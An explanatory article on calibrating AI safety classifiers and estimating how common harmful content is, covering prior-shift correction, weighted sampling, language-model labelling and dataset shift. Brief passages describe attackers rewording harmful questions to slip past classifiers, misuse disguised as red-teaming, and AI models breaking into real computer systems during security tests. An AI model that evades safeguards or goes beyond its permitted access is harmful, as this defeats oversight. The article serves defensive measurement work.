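Retraining is worthwhile when it adds information, such as new kinds of attack or harmless traffic that the first dataset lacked. Retraining only to change the mix of classes usually isn't. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) compared retraining a network with correcting its outputs, using standard image collections with 100 to 1,000 classes. They trained networks on sets with very uneven class sizes and tested them on even ones, and for one collection they also did the reverse. The correction used the known test priors, and the retraining used the same images, sampled to match those priors. The table gives accuracy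 in percent.

| Collection and shift | Uncorrected | Corrected, prior from label counts | Corrected, prior from average scores | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, uneven to even | 31.7 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR100, even to uneven | 63.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 30.0 |

Correction beat retraining every time, though each case included only one retraining run. When the classes in the training set were uneven in size, retraining did worse than doing nothing, probably because it repeated the few images of rare classes so often that the network memorised them.

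The corrections in the two middle columns remove different training priors. One is each label's share of the training set, and the other is the model's average score for each class on that set. These can differ because a network doesn't always learn the prior that its labels imply. On Places365, using the average scores added five percentage points and made the results much more stable between runs. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) also corrects for the learned prior, which raised the accuracy of ten published image-recognition methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points. A safety team can check which prior its classifier learned by averaging the classifier's scores over the training data. If half of the data is harmful but the average score is 0.6, the label counts give the wrong constant for the correction.

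### Combining the correction with recalibration

Subtracting the right constant fixes scores that are too high by the same amount everywhere. Neural networks are often also overconfident, meaning their log-odds are too far from zero in both directions. Ordinary recalibration corrects this by fitting a simple function of the model's scores to labelled data held out from training.

Temperature scaling, the most popular calibration method, divides the log-odds by a single number T. It can't correct a change in prevalence, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 for any T. If a classifier trained on evenly split data gives an item 0.5, and 1 in 10,000 items in deployment is harmful, the score should fall to 0.0001.

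Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope, which corrects overconfidence, and adds an intercept, which can adjust for a change in prevalence.

Isotonic regression fits a step function and assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. This takes many labelled examples of both harmful and harmless content. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 items contains only about ten harmful ones. The fitted function would then assign a probability of exactly zero to every item scoring below the lowest of those ten, and no later correction could change this, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero.

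In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a method that adds an intercept for each class. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy, and applied them to test sets in which the largest class was between 1 and 10 times as common as the smallest. They fitted each method with and without weights that made the calibration data match the deployment prevalence. Only the method with both intercepts and weights kept calibration error close to zero over the whole range. Compared with no recalibration, it reduced expected cost, a metric that here counted all errors equally, by 25 percent on average. It still worked when the prevalences it was given were slightly wrong. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

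A developer can also calibrate the scores and correct for prevalence in separate steps, first fitting a slope and intercept on held-out data with a known share of harmful items, then shifting the result to the deployment rate. The shift must start from the prevalence in the calibration data, even if the training data had a different one. Suppose a classifier trained on evenly split data is calibrated with Platt scaling on a set that is 5 percent harmful. Its scores now match a prevalence of 5 percent, so adjusting them to 1 in 10,000 takes a log-odds shift of −6.3. Using −9.2, the shift from the training data, would count part of the change twice and make the odds 19 times too low.

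The order matters because rescaling after the shift also rescales the shift. If a model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, T should be 2. Dividing by 2 after subtracting 9.2 removes only 4.6, which leaves the odds 100 times too high. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts* states more generally that the adjustment gives unbiased results only if the model is first calibrated on its training distribution.

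Calibration doesn't always help. Sipka and colleagues recalibrated networks trained on imbalanced data, using a temperature and an intercept for each class. When they then took the training prior from label counts, accuracy fell on all three datasets, including a drop from 34.0 to 30.4 percent on CIFAR100. When they took the prior from the recalibrated model's average scores instead, accuracy rose slightly on all three. Recalibration had changed the prior built into the scores, so the label counts no longer described it. They also warn that a separate intercept for each class can overfit a small validation set. A yes-or-no safety classifier needs only one intercept, so overfitting is less of a risk.

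Godau and colleagues fit the calibrator on a weighted calibration set, which calibrates the scores and corrects for the deployment rate in one step but requires a new fit whenever that rate changes. If the two steps are separate, only the final constant has to change. Their workflow ends with a test on labelled data from the new setting, a step they call indispensable.

### Small errors near the top of the scale

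The tests above involve mild shifts. The largest shift in the medical image study, from equal classes to a ratio of ten to one, changes the log-odds by 2.3. For a safety classifier trained on evenly split data and used where 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, the change is four times as large. The formula is just as valid there, but it greatly magnifies small errors in high scores.

In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) worked out how large the errors could become. Their method groups items into bins by score, measures the share of positives in each bin on labelled data, and applies the prior correction to that share. In a simulation where positives rose from 50 to 80 percent, only the corrected scores were almost perfectly calibrated.

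They also proved a limit on the error after correction. One part of the limit comes from errors in the class weights, and the other comes from errors in the original shares. The second part is proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. That ratio was 4 in the simulation, but it is 9,999 when harmful content goes from half of the data to 1 in 10,000. The original shares would then have to be accurate to about 5 in a million to guarantee corrected probabilities within 10 percentage points of the true values.

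The correction magnifies errors most at scores near 1, where the likely harmful items are, and shrinks them at low scores. At a deployment rate of 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.9999 corresponds to a 50 percent chance that the item is harmful, and a score of 0.9998 to 33 percent.

Telling such scores apart takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose a calibration set has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless items, and 4,000 of the harmful ones fall in the top bin. The corrected chance of harm in that bin is 100 percent if no harmless items land there, 29 percent if one does, and 17 percent if two do.

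With a million harmless items, about 200 would fall in the bin at the same error rate, and the estimate would usually be between 26 and 32 percent. Ordinary traffic can easily supply a million, since nearly all of it is harmless. Reviewers would still have to check the high-scoring items, because most of the harmful items in the sample will be among them.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If a model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, an item that scores 0.9999 has an estimated 50 percent chance of being harmful after the prior correction alone. Halving the log-odds before the correction lowers the estimate to 1 percent.

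Rounding near 1 can be a problem even inside the model. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a probability above about 0.998 is stored as exactly 1. At a deployment rate of 1 in 10,000, items whose real chance of being harmful is anywhere from 5 to 100 percent would all get that same score. Computing the log-odds directly as the difference between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe", at higher precision, and applying the correction to that difference avoids the problem. This doesn't help with a guard model that writes out its reasoning and settles on a verdict before it produces the score, because the difference is then extreme for almost every item.

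### Guard models and several kinds of harm

When a guard model's score comes from the probability of a single word, it may be unclear which prior the correction should remove. The score depends on the model's original training on general text, its later training on labelled examples and the wording of its instructions, so the share of harmful examples in the last dataset may not match that prior.

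Liu and colleagues tested guard models on a prompt containing only a space and found that their starting points varied widely. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5 percent, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it 29.4 percent. When the prompt was just the word "unsafe", Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5 to 18.2 percent.

Contextual calibration corrects the scores by dividing each verdict's probability by the probability it gets for an empty input. It reduced average calibration error on prompts for five of six models, mostly by a small amount, but WildGuard's error rose from 14.4 to 24.1 percent. When the models judged responses, temperature scaling was more reliable and improved calibration for eight of nine models.

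Batch calibration instead divides by the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled items, and it increased average calibration error on prompts for all six models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mix of safe and unsafe prompts in the test sets caused this. The method treats an uneven average as bias, so it pushes predictions towards an even split. On real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, this would undo the prior correction. It is safer to fit a slope and an intercept on labelled data with a known mix, then adjust for the deployment rate.

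A classifier that covers several kinds of harm needs a separate constant for each. Suppose a model sorts messages into harmless, harassment and weapons, which make up 50, 25 and 25 percent of its training data but 98.99, 1 and 0.01 percent of messages in deployment. One message scores 0.05 for harmless, 0.35 for harassment and 0.60 for weapons. Multiplying each score by the ratio of that class's deployment rate to its training rate, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives probabilities of 87 percent for harmless, 12 percent for harassment and 0.2 percent for weapons. The correction has made harassment more likely than weapons, and this kind of reversal can't happen when there is only one score.

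Many guard models give one score for "unsafe" and name the category afterwards. Correcting that score by a single constant gives the wrong result for most items, because the mix of harms within "unsafe" also differs between training and deployment. In the same example, a message that scores 0.95 for weapons and 0.05 for harmless has a 0.4 percent chance of being harmful. If we treat the 0.95 as a general "unsafe" score and correct it for the overall fall in harmful content from 50 to 1.01 percent, we get 16 percent, which is about 40 times too high.

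## Estimating how common harmful content is in deployment

To correct a classifier's scores, a developer needs to know the prevalence of harmful content in deployment, which the classifier's output doesn't directly provide. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier flags 100,890 conversations. Counting flags would therefore overstate the number of harmful conversations about a hundredfold. Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against this in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, and also against summing raw scores as if they were probabilities. Better estimates need either labels from deployment or strong assumptions about what has stayed the same since training.

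### Labelling a random sample

The most dependable method is to have people label a random sample of conversations. If the labels are right, the harmful share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, however bad the classifier is. This is expensive because nearly all the conversations people label are harmless.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful conversations the labellers find. If they can expect to find k, chance makes the actual number vary by about √k, so the relative standard error is

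√k / k = 1/√k

Estimating prevalence with a relative standard error of 20 percent requires finding about 25 harmful examples. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that means labeling about 250,000 examples. At 30 seconds each, labeling would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about 0.65 to 1.5 in 10,000.

A sample often contains no harmful conversations. If the prevalence is p, the chance of finding none among n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So when n labeled conversations include no harmful ones, the 95 percent upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 10,000 labels, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of that size is weak evidence of safety, because it would happen 37 percent of the time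 even if 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful.

| Prevalence | Labels for a 20% standard error | Labels for a 10% standard error | Labels without a find to show that harm is rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 25 million | 100 million | 3 million |

The standard error reflects only random sampling error in the period sampled, not later changes in the rate. If one account sent 400 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations, closing it could cut the next day's rate by 40 percent. The unit of counting also matters, because that account greatly raises the share of conversations that are harmful but barely changes the share of accounts that misuse the service.

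### Sampling more where scores are high

A classifier can make labelling more efficient even if its scores are badly calibrated. The developer samples high-scoring conversations more often than low-scoring ones, then weights each find to undo the imbalance. A harmful conversation that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10, and one that had a 1 in 330 chance counts as 330. If πᵢ is the chance of selecting conversation i, and N is the number of conversations in the traffic, the estimate is

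prevalence = (1/N) × (sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful conversations in the sample)

This is unbiased as long as every conversation had some chance of being selected and the developer knows that chance. In the running example, suppose labellers read 10,000 flagged conversations and 30,000 unflagged ones.

| Group | Conversations | Truly harmful | Labels | Each find counts as | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
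| Flagged | 100,890 | 900 | 10,000 | 10 | 89 |
| Not flagged | 9,899,110 | 100 | 30,000 | 330 | 0.3 |

The relative standard error is about 20 percent, so these 40,000 labels do the work of 250,000 random ones.

Three quarters of the labels go to unflagged conversations, even though almost none of these are harmful, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Labelling only flagged conversations would miss them all. Wu and Resnick suggest Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here it would assign about 23 percent of the labels to flagged conversations, close to the split in the table.

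An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. About three times in four, the labellers find no harmful conversations in the unflagged sample, and the estimate is about 900. Otherwise they usually find one, which adds 330 to the estimate. When they find none, the rule of three still puts the upper limit at 1 harmful conversation in 10,000 for the whole unflagged group, or about 990. The day's total could then be close to 1,900, more than twice the estimate.

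### Language models as labellers

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, combines this kind of sampling with labels from a language model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run daily for more than a year. The system measures the share of views that went to violating content, so an image seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once.

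Each item gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. Setting ν and γ to 1 makes the weight roughly views times score, and setting γ to 0 removes the score from the weight. The small constant ε gives items with a score near zero some chance of selection. New items with no score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

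Dividing an item's weight by the total gives p, its chance of selection on each draw. With a label of 1 for violating items and 0 for others, the estimate is

prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) / sum of (views / p)

The safety models affect only which items are sampled, so a worse model widens the confidence interval without biasing the estimate. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, the team runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the two estimates agree within their uncertainty. The team also stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of content, so it can answer many questions from one sample.

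A multimodal language model then reads the policy and the item and returns a label, a reason and a confidence. This cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95 percent. Before launching a metric, the team tests the model and its instructions on a gold set of items labelled by policy experts. In internal tests on these sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2 percent of human reviewers' and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5 percent. After launch, human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the gold-set test with fresh items.

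Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. The smallest weekly change the system can reliably detect depends on how many violating items it finds each day. Dividing that count by the number of labels gives the violating share of the sample, and dividing that share by the gain from score-weighting gives the violating share of views. The last column shows the result, which is a rough minimum because uneven weights make the real system less efficient than this calculation assumes.

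| Policy area | Labels a day | Gain in violating share from using scores | Detectable weekly change | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% | 0.8% |

All three rates are well above 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, 100,000 labels a day and a tenfold gain would yield about 100 harmful examples a day, which is still enough for a useful estimate. At 1 in a million, the same effort would yield about one a day.

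Wrong labels are a bigger obstacle than sample size. Suppose a labeller, human or machine, wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations harmful. In the sample of 40,000 above, this adds about 10 false positives among the flagged conversations and 30 among the others. Each of those 30 counts as 330 conversations, so the estimate rises from 1,000 to about 11,000. Rereading everything labelled harmful more carefully would remove most of this error with little work, since there are only about 130 such conversations. It would not find harmful conversations that the labeller marked harmless.

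Gold sets are poorly suited to measuring the rate of such errors, because a set with 1,000 harmless items would contain only one on average. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day swings come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics. Labelling more items doesn't help when the main problem is the quality of the labelling decisions.

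### Correcting a raw flag rate

If a developer knows a classifier's error rates, it seems possible to skip the sample and work backwards from the flag rate. The flag rate, the share of traffic that the classifier flags, is the denominator of the precision formula:

flag rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978:

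prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the flag rate is 1.0089 percent, the true positive rate is 90 percent and the false positive rate is 1 percent. The formula gives 0.0089 / 89, or 0.01 percent, which is the true prevalence.

If the developer instead believes the false positive rate is 1.01 percent, the numerator becomes 1.0089 − 1.01, and the estimated prevalence is negative. If the developer believes it is 0.99 percent, the estimate is 0.021 percent, about twice the true prevalence. These errors of 0.01 percentage points distort the estimate so much because they are as large as the prevalence itself, and almost all flags are false positives. Errors in the true positive rate matter much less. If the developer believes that rate is 80 percent instead of 90, the estimate rises by only about 13 percent.

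Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough is impractical here. To estimate prevalence with a 20 percent standard error, the developer would have to know that rate to within about 0.002 percentage points, which takes about 31 million labelled harmless conversations. That is about 125 times as many labels as a random sample would need, and a developer who labelled that much traffic could count the harmful conversations in it directly.

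The formula works when harm is common, or when the false positive rate is far below the prevalence. It applies to labellers as well as classifiers. Dobi and colleagues include it as an optional correction for their language model's mistakes, but in production they omit it to keep the metric simple and track the model's error rates instead.

### Estimates from scores alone

Several methods can estimate prevalence from unlabelled deployment data. Like the correction formula, they all assume prior shift, in which only the proportions of harmful and harmless items change.

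Confusion-matrix inversion, which Lipton and colleagues popularised in 2018, extends the Rogan-Gladen formula to many classes. A confusion matrix records how often items of each true class receive each predicted label. The developer measures it on labelled validation data, then finds the class proportions that would produce the predictions seen in deployment. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, the method reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula and is just as sensitive to the false positive rate. A later version, RLLS, adds regularisation, which makes the estimate more stable by pulling it towards the training proportions. If the classifier was trained on evenly split data, this makes rare harmful content look more common than it is.

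Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem, uses the scores themselves. It alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every score for the current guess at prevalence, using the same formula as for a known deployment rate.
2. Average the corrected scores, and take the average as the next guess.

The process repeats until the guess stops changing. Under prior shift and with accurate scores, the final guess is the maximum likelihood estimate, the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable.

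In the running example, suppose the classifier reports only a flag or no flag. If its training data was evenly split, a flag is equivalent to a score of 0.989 and no flag to a score of 0.092. Starting from 50 percent, the estimate falls to 10.1 percent after one round, 2.0 percent after two and 0.86 percent after three. It then takes several hundred more rounds to approach the true value of 0.01 percent, so a developer who stops early would get a figure that is far too high. With the false positive rate set at 1.01 percent, the estimate falls to zero instead, which hides the negative answer but leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

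Full scores carry more information than flags. Harmless conversations may get the highest scores so rarely that they no longer far outnumber the harmful conversations with those scores. EM gives these scores the most weight, so its estimate depends on calibration at the very top of the range.

Good results in published tests also depended on calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) summarises earlier work by Alexandari and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues. In that work, EM consistently beat confusion-matrix methods when researchers first calibrated the classifier with a method that also corrects bias towards particular classes. EM also did better when they took the training prior from the model's average scores on validation data instead of from label counts. Garg and colleagues showed that both EM and confusion-matrix methods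 match the distribution of predictions in deployment to the one expected from validation data. But EM needs the probabilities for every class to be calibrated, and weaker forms of calibration don't guarantee a correct estimate.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that relies less on exact probabilities. It first accepts the predicted labels of the items the classifier is most confident about and counts the classes. It then works through the remaining items from most to least confident, corrects each item's scores with the proportions counted so far, and adds the item's most likely label to the count. A final pass applies the resulting proportions to every item. The method consistently beat EM in their experiments.

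The method assumes that confident predictions are nearly always right, which is reasonable for pictures of ten kinds of object. That assumption can fail badly for rare harms. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, a score of 0.99 from a classifier trained on evenly split data means only a 1 percent chance of harm. The initial count would then include many false positives, and the later corrections would be based on that count.

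Other methods track prevalence as it changes. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) starts from a probability distribution over the possible class proportions. The distribution's parameters act much like counts of imaginary items added to the real counts before calculating proportions, and the method adjusts them as it learns. The online version updates its estimate after each new item without reprocessing the whole batch. The batch version reduced the error in estimated proportions by up to 40 percent compared with the best earlier methods, and the online version by up to 12 percent.

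Hu and Barria also prove that an online estimate must trade speed against accuracy. This tradeoff is severe for rare harms. An estimate based mostly on the last 10,000 conversations would follow changes quickly, but it would include only about one harmful conversation. Even with a perfect classifier, a modestly precise estimate needs 25 harmful conversations, so it would have to draw on the last 250,000 conversations.

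None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of a safety classifier. In Saerens and colleagues' artificial data, each class made up at least 10 percent. Zhang and colleagues used the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test sets have 10,000 images each, so a class at 1 in 10,000 would contain a single image. Hu and Barria used CIFAR100 and ImageNet, with 100 and 1,000 classes and deliberately uneven proportions. Individual classes can be rare in that data, but no single harmless class makes up 99.99 percent of it. Their error measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, also gives rare classes little weight. Doubling a two-class estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds only about 0.00003 to the divergence.

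### What has to stay the same

Wu and Resnick use a two-phase framework to set out the assumptions behind such estimates. In the calibration phase, researchers label a sample from a base dataset and learn how the classifier's scores relate to true labels. They can choose the sample by score, as in the weighted sampling above. In the extrapolation phase, they apply the classifier to a new, unlabeled dataset and infer its prevalence by assuming that part of this relationship has stayed the same.

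One can assume prior shift again, meaning that harmful and harmless items each keep their own distribution of scores. The alternative is to assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that items with a given score are as likely to be harmful as before. The choice can change the estimate enormously. Suppose the share of conversations that the service's classifier flags rises from 1.009 to 1.1 percent.

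| What stays the same | New estimate of prevalence | Change | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates | 0.112% | 11 times higher | 9.2% |
| Chance of harm given a flag or no flag | 0.0108% | 8% higher | 0.9% |

If the error rates are stable, only a surge in harmful conversations can explain the extra flags, but if the calibration curve is stable, most of the extra flags are false positives, as most of the old ones were. Wu and Resnick write that assuming stable error rates amplifies changes in the scores and can produce estimates stuck at 0 or 100 percent, while assuming a stable calibration curve dampens those changes and limits how far the estimate can move.

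How the labels arise gives some guidance on which of the two assumptions to use, though both can fail at once in real traffic. A person who wants to build a weapon has that aim before writing anything, so the label in a sense causes the text. This favours assuming that the score distribution for each label is stable. Whether a comment is toxic depends on how readers judge its words, so the text causes the label. This favours assuming a stable calibration curve, but the curve can still shift because different kinds of text can receive the same score and their mix may change.

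Labeling a small random sample of flagged conversations can show which assumption fits better. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about 46 harmful conversations if error rates are stable, and about 4 or 5 if the calibration curve is stable.

Wu and Resnick applied the framework to comments on news topics in 2022. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and calibrated it on comments from August 2021 that crowdworkers had labelled. On average, they estimated that 12.9 percent of comments on YouTube, 9.4 percent on Twitter and 7.8 percent on Reddit were toxic. The estimates for each week varied by method, but YouTube's were consistently the highest. They also found that a more accurate classifier makes the estimate less sensitive to a wrong assumption. An ordinary classifier may be accurate enough for this at 10 percent prevalence, but the classifier in the example clearly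 isn't at 1 in 10,000.

### A search of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors who rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The company therefore had to look for very rare misuse after the fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no flag rate to start from.

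Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read what the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the search covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither.

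Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmful or legitimate ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

Dividing 62 by 133 million doesn't give a meaningful prevalence, because the first figure is a number of flagged transcripts and the second is a number of exchanges, and one transcript can contain many exchanges. Prevalence also depends on what counts as harmful. Red-teaming transcripts contain many harmful requests, but none of these are misuse if the people who wrote them did so as part of their work.

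The search limits how much misuse there could have been, provided that the model would have caught a reasonable share of it. If the model flags half of all transcripts that contain real misuse, and there were five, the chance of missing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so finding none would suggest that there were at most four. If it flags only a tenth, there could have been as many as 28. Both limits are far tighter than a random sample could give. Even reading 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts by hand and finding no misuse would only show that misuse was rarer than 1 in 10,000.

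This reasoning assumes that misses are independent, but the model would tend to miss many people who hide their purpose in similar ways. Anthropic could estimate the model's true positive rate by checking how many known attempts from its own red-teaming the model flagged. But red-teamers who ask openly are easier to catch than people trying to avoid notice.

The red-teaming transcripts are also the weakest part of the review. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would look like red-teaming. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is still consistent with misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378.

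A search can also miss rare events by leaving out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic (2026) assessed incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The selection had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

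## When more than the base rate changes

The correction formula and most methods for estimating prevalence without labels are valid only under prior shift, a condition safety data rarely meet. Without it, adjusting scores by a constant based on prevalence gives wrong probabilities, and a false positive rate measured on one test set may be far below or above the rate in real traffic.

### The assumption and the alternatives

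Let x stand for an item's features, meaning everything about it that the classifier can use. Prior shift requires harmful items to look the same in deployment as in training, and harmless items too:

p_deployment(x | harmful) = p_training(x | harmful)

p_deployment(x | harmless) = p_training(x | harmless)

Under prior shift, only the base rate changes. If 9 percent of harmful training prompts mention a certain pathogen, 9 percent of harmful prompts in traffic mention it too. Every item's likelihood ratio stays the same, and so do the true and false positive rates. The table compares prior shift with covariate shift, concept shift, and shifts that combine several changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the first three.

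| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | The share of harmful items | What harmful items look like, and what harmless items look like | A developer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless chats, drawn at random from the traffic the classifier will screen |
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | The chance of harm for an item with given features | A university buys access to a chatbot, so chemistry questions become more common, but each is as likely to be harmful as before |
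| Concept shift | The chance of harm for an item with given features | Nothing in general | A company starts to allow requests for help with security testing, so text that it used to label harmful is now harmless |
| Joint shift | Both the features and the share of harmful items | Only what further assumptions specify | A service opens in a new country, where people write in other languages and fraud is more common |

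The general formula that Tasche derived shows what the prior correction leaves out. For two classes, it can be written in log-odds:

deployment log-odds = model's log-odds + log(ratio of prior odds) + log(h₁/h₀)

Here h₁ is the frequency of the item's features among harmful items in deployment divided by their frequency among harmful items in training, and h₀ is the same ratio for harmless items. Suppose expert chemistry questions are 20 times as common among harmless conversations in deployment as among harmless training examples, while harmful conversations haven't changed. The prior correction then makes the odds of harm 20 times too high for these questions. If it gives one of them a 50 percent chance of being harmful, the real chance is about 5 percent.

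Tasche also examines factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio of an item's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training is the product of two factors, one depending on its features and the other on its label. The ratio h₁/h₀ is then the same for every item, so a constant still corrects the scores, but prevalence alone doesn't determine that constant. Tasche shows that nobody can fully identify such a shift without deployment labels or further assumptions. Unlabelled data isn't even enough to tell whether prior shift or covariate shift has occurred.

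### Why safety data break the assumption

Models and red-teamers write many of the harmful training examples, and their prompts can differ from real misuse in length, style and vocabulary. A classifier may then learn to recognise the source of a prompt instead of its intent. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, with 47 percent of the prompts malicious. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could infer the label from any feature that identified the dataset.

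Fomin trained linear probes on a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and pooled the results, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a random benign prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Pooling scores from separately trained probes could account for part of the fall, but accuracy on individual datasets also dropped, by between 1 and 25 percentage points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Reweighting examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap, which fits the theory, since these methods change the prior and the problem lies in the features.

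Harmless training examples are often unusual too, because developers choose many of them for being close to the line between permitted and forbidden content, to help the classifier learn where that line is. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding generated examples of permitted content improved robustness to attacks by more than 40 percent. But the researchers left automated red-teaming data out of their chemical weapons classifiers because its "benign" prompts were so similar to forbidden ones that the labels were noisy.

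A large share of borderline examples in the training data distorts the corrected scores. Suppose half of the harmless training items are borderline, compared with 1 in 1,000 harmless items in traffic. For a borderline item, h₀ is then 0.002. If harmful items look the same in traffic as in training, the prior correction makes that item's odds of harm 500 times too low. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a borderline item that scores 0.5 after training on evenly split data gets a corrected probability of 0.01 percent, but its real probability of being harmful is nearly 5 percent.

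People who misuse a system also adapt to the classifier. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a guarded model, the most successful participants mainly reworded harmful questions to look innocuous or prompted the model to give very long answers. None of the successful attacks used well-known published jailbreaks. As attackers adapt, the harmful items that remain are those that least resemble the training data, so the true positive rate falls, and no correction based on older attacks can restore it.

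### False positives depend on who is asking

A false positive rate is an average over a particular set of harmless items. Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons classifiers had a false positive rate of 1.50 percent on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26.05 percent on chemistry questions from GPQA, which experts wrote to be difficult even for graduate students. If the true positive rate is the same in both settings, a flag on an expert question is about 17 times weaker as evidence of harm.

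Real chats showed a smaller difference. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the model itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. On the company's general traffic, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on the exam questions, which suggests that the false positives are partly due to small models' limited ability in chemistry.

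Other classifiers' false positive rates also depend on which benign prompts they receive. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested guard models on 100 ordinary benign prompts and 100 benign prompts chosen to be difficult. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked about 13 percent of the ordinary prompts and 78 percent of the difficult ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1 and 10 percent. Because the samples were small, the researchers stand by the pattern but not the exact rates. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that one classifier scored 62 percent of benign creative-writing prompts as unsafe.

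A low overall false positive rate can hide such a group. Suppose the service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, has a classifier that catches 90 percent of harmful conversations and has an overall false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose also that chemistry researchers account for 20,000 of the conversations, or 1 in 500, and misuse the service no more often than anyone else.

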